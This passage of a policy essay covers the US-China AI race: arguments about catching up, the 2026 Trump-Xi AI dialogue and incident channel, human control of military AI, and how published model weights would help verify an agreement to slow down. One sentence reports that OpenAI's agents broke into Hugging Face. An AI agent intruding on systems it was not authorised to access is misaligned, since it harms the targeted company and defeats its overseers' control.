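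Bauschard also points out that Amodei is inconsistent, because he fears that advanced AI might escape human control but assumes, when he writes about China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. Amodei could reasonably reply that AI would be dangerous in either case, since Beijing could misuse an obedient AI and a disobedient one would be dangerous no matter who owned it. But then winning the race would not protect the United States from a disobedient AI.

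The columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that a country that falls behind might never recover, because better AI builds better AI. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells AI-driven weapons and so benefits when governments worry about an arms race. Thiessen contrasts AI with the Cold War, when the United States could always close a missile gap by building more missiles.

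Parrack's numbers help to test this claim. Suppose the United States slowed too much and fell three months behind. If it returned to full speed and moved 1.9 times as fast as China, it would catch up in about 3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 months. The loss would be permanent only if China's better models had sped up its research by at least 1.9 times compared with America's, enough to cancel the compute advantage. So far, a few months' lead has not given American companies nearly that much protection from Chinese competitors. That could change as AI does more of the research. A country would then need to notice quickly that it was falling behind, which would be hard if the other side kept its best models secret.

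A large lead has dangers too. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might attack American interests, sabotage the companies or move against Taiwan before the advantage became permanent. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make many of the chips behind America's compute advantage, so a war there would threaten the advantage that is supposed to let the United States slow down without losing its lead.

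Liu and Widder object to the idea of a race. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek after its success in January 2025. American officials cited its Nvidia chips as evidence that chips were getting past export controls, while Chinese state media cited them as evidence that a blockade had failed. Users of the Chinese site Zhihu noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software, while Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof that there is a race.

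The study explains why the same event can support opposite policies. It doesn't rule out real differences between models, such as Kimi K3's weakness at attacking browsers. But a government that focused on the differences that threatened it might accept more delay than one that wanted to be first at everything.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. According to the White House, the September meeting established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would happen by November.

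Both governments announced the incident channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for, or what each side would tell the other. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and such a channel could have been useful. Amodei welcomed the channel, but it does not slow anyone's research.

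In September, Xi called for AI to remain under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They repeated these positions in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But according to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, he said afterwards that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details.

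Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

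*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. A human is involved when an officer approves each strike, but also when an officer switches on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets by itself. An outsider who sees a missile land cannot tell which happened, and an army could change the software after an inspection.

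The talks may still lead to something firmer. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. This would give the two countries the option of an agreement later, even if neither wants one now.

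### What published weights let each side check

A verifiable agreement to slow down would need something like the audits Larsen and Dean propose, carried out in both countries. Inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and check what companies were using them for. Each government would worry that the inspectors were spies, and each might hide a data centre. Export controls could make verification harder in the long run by leading China to make more of its own chips. American officials know roughly how many chips Nvidia sells, but they would know less about chips made in China.

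If China and the United States both promised not to release models above a certain capability, China's open-weight releases would make its compliance easier to check than America's. British and American institutes could publish tests of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, and once a model's weights are public, anyone can repeat such tests without the developer's permission. Chinese testers of a closed American model see only what the company's service lets through, and they may not have access to the model at all. To make the agreement fair, American companies might have to give access to evaluators whom Beijing trusted.

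| Commitment | Developer publishes its weights | Developer keeps its weights closed |
|---|---|---|
| Release nothing above an agreed capability | Anyone can detect a violation, but nobody can undo it | Outsiders need access to check, but the developer can withdraw the model |
| Limit the compute used for training | The size of the model is visible, but the amount of training is not | Outsiders need an auditor |
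| Slow down unreleased research | The weights of older models reveal little | Outsiders need an auditor or embedded evaluators |
| Suspend a model after a serious incident | Impossible for copies that people already have | Possible |

Publishing a forbidden model would also give a government little advantage, since the other country could download it the same day. A government that wanted an advantage would keep its best model secret, and inspectors could not detect it by examining published weights. A company might still break the agreement and publish a model to win customers, and thousands of people could have copies by the time testers in the other country reported the violation. An agreement on open-weight models would therefore need inspectors to test each model before its release, while both governments could still stop it.
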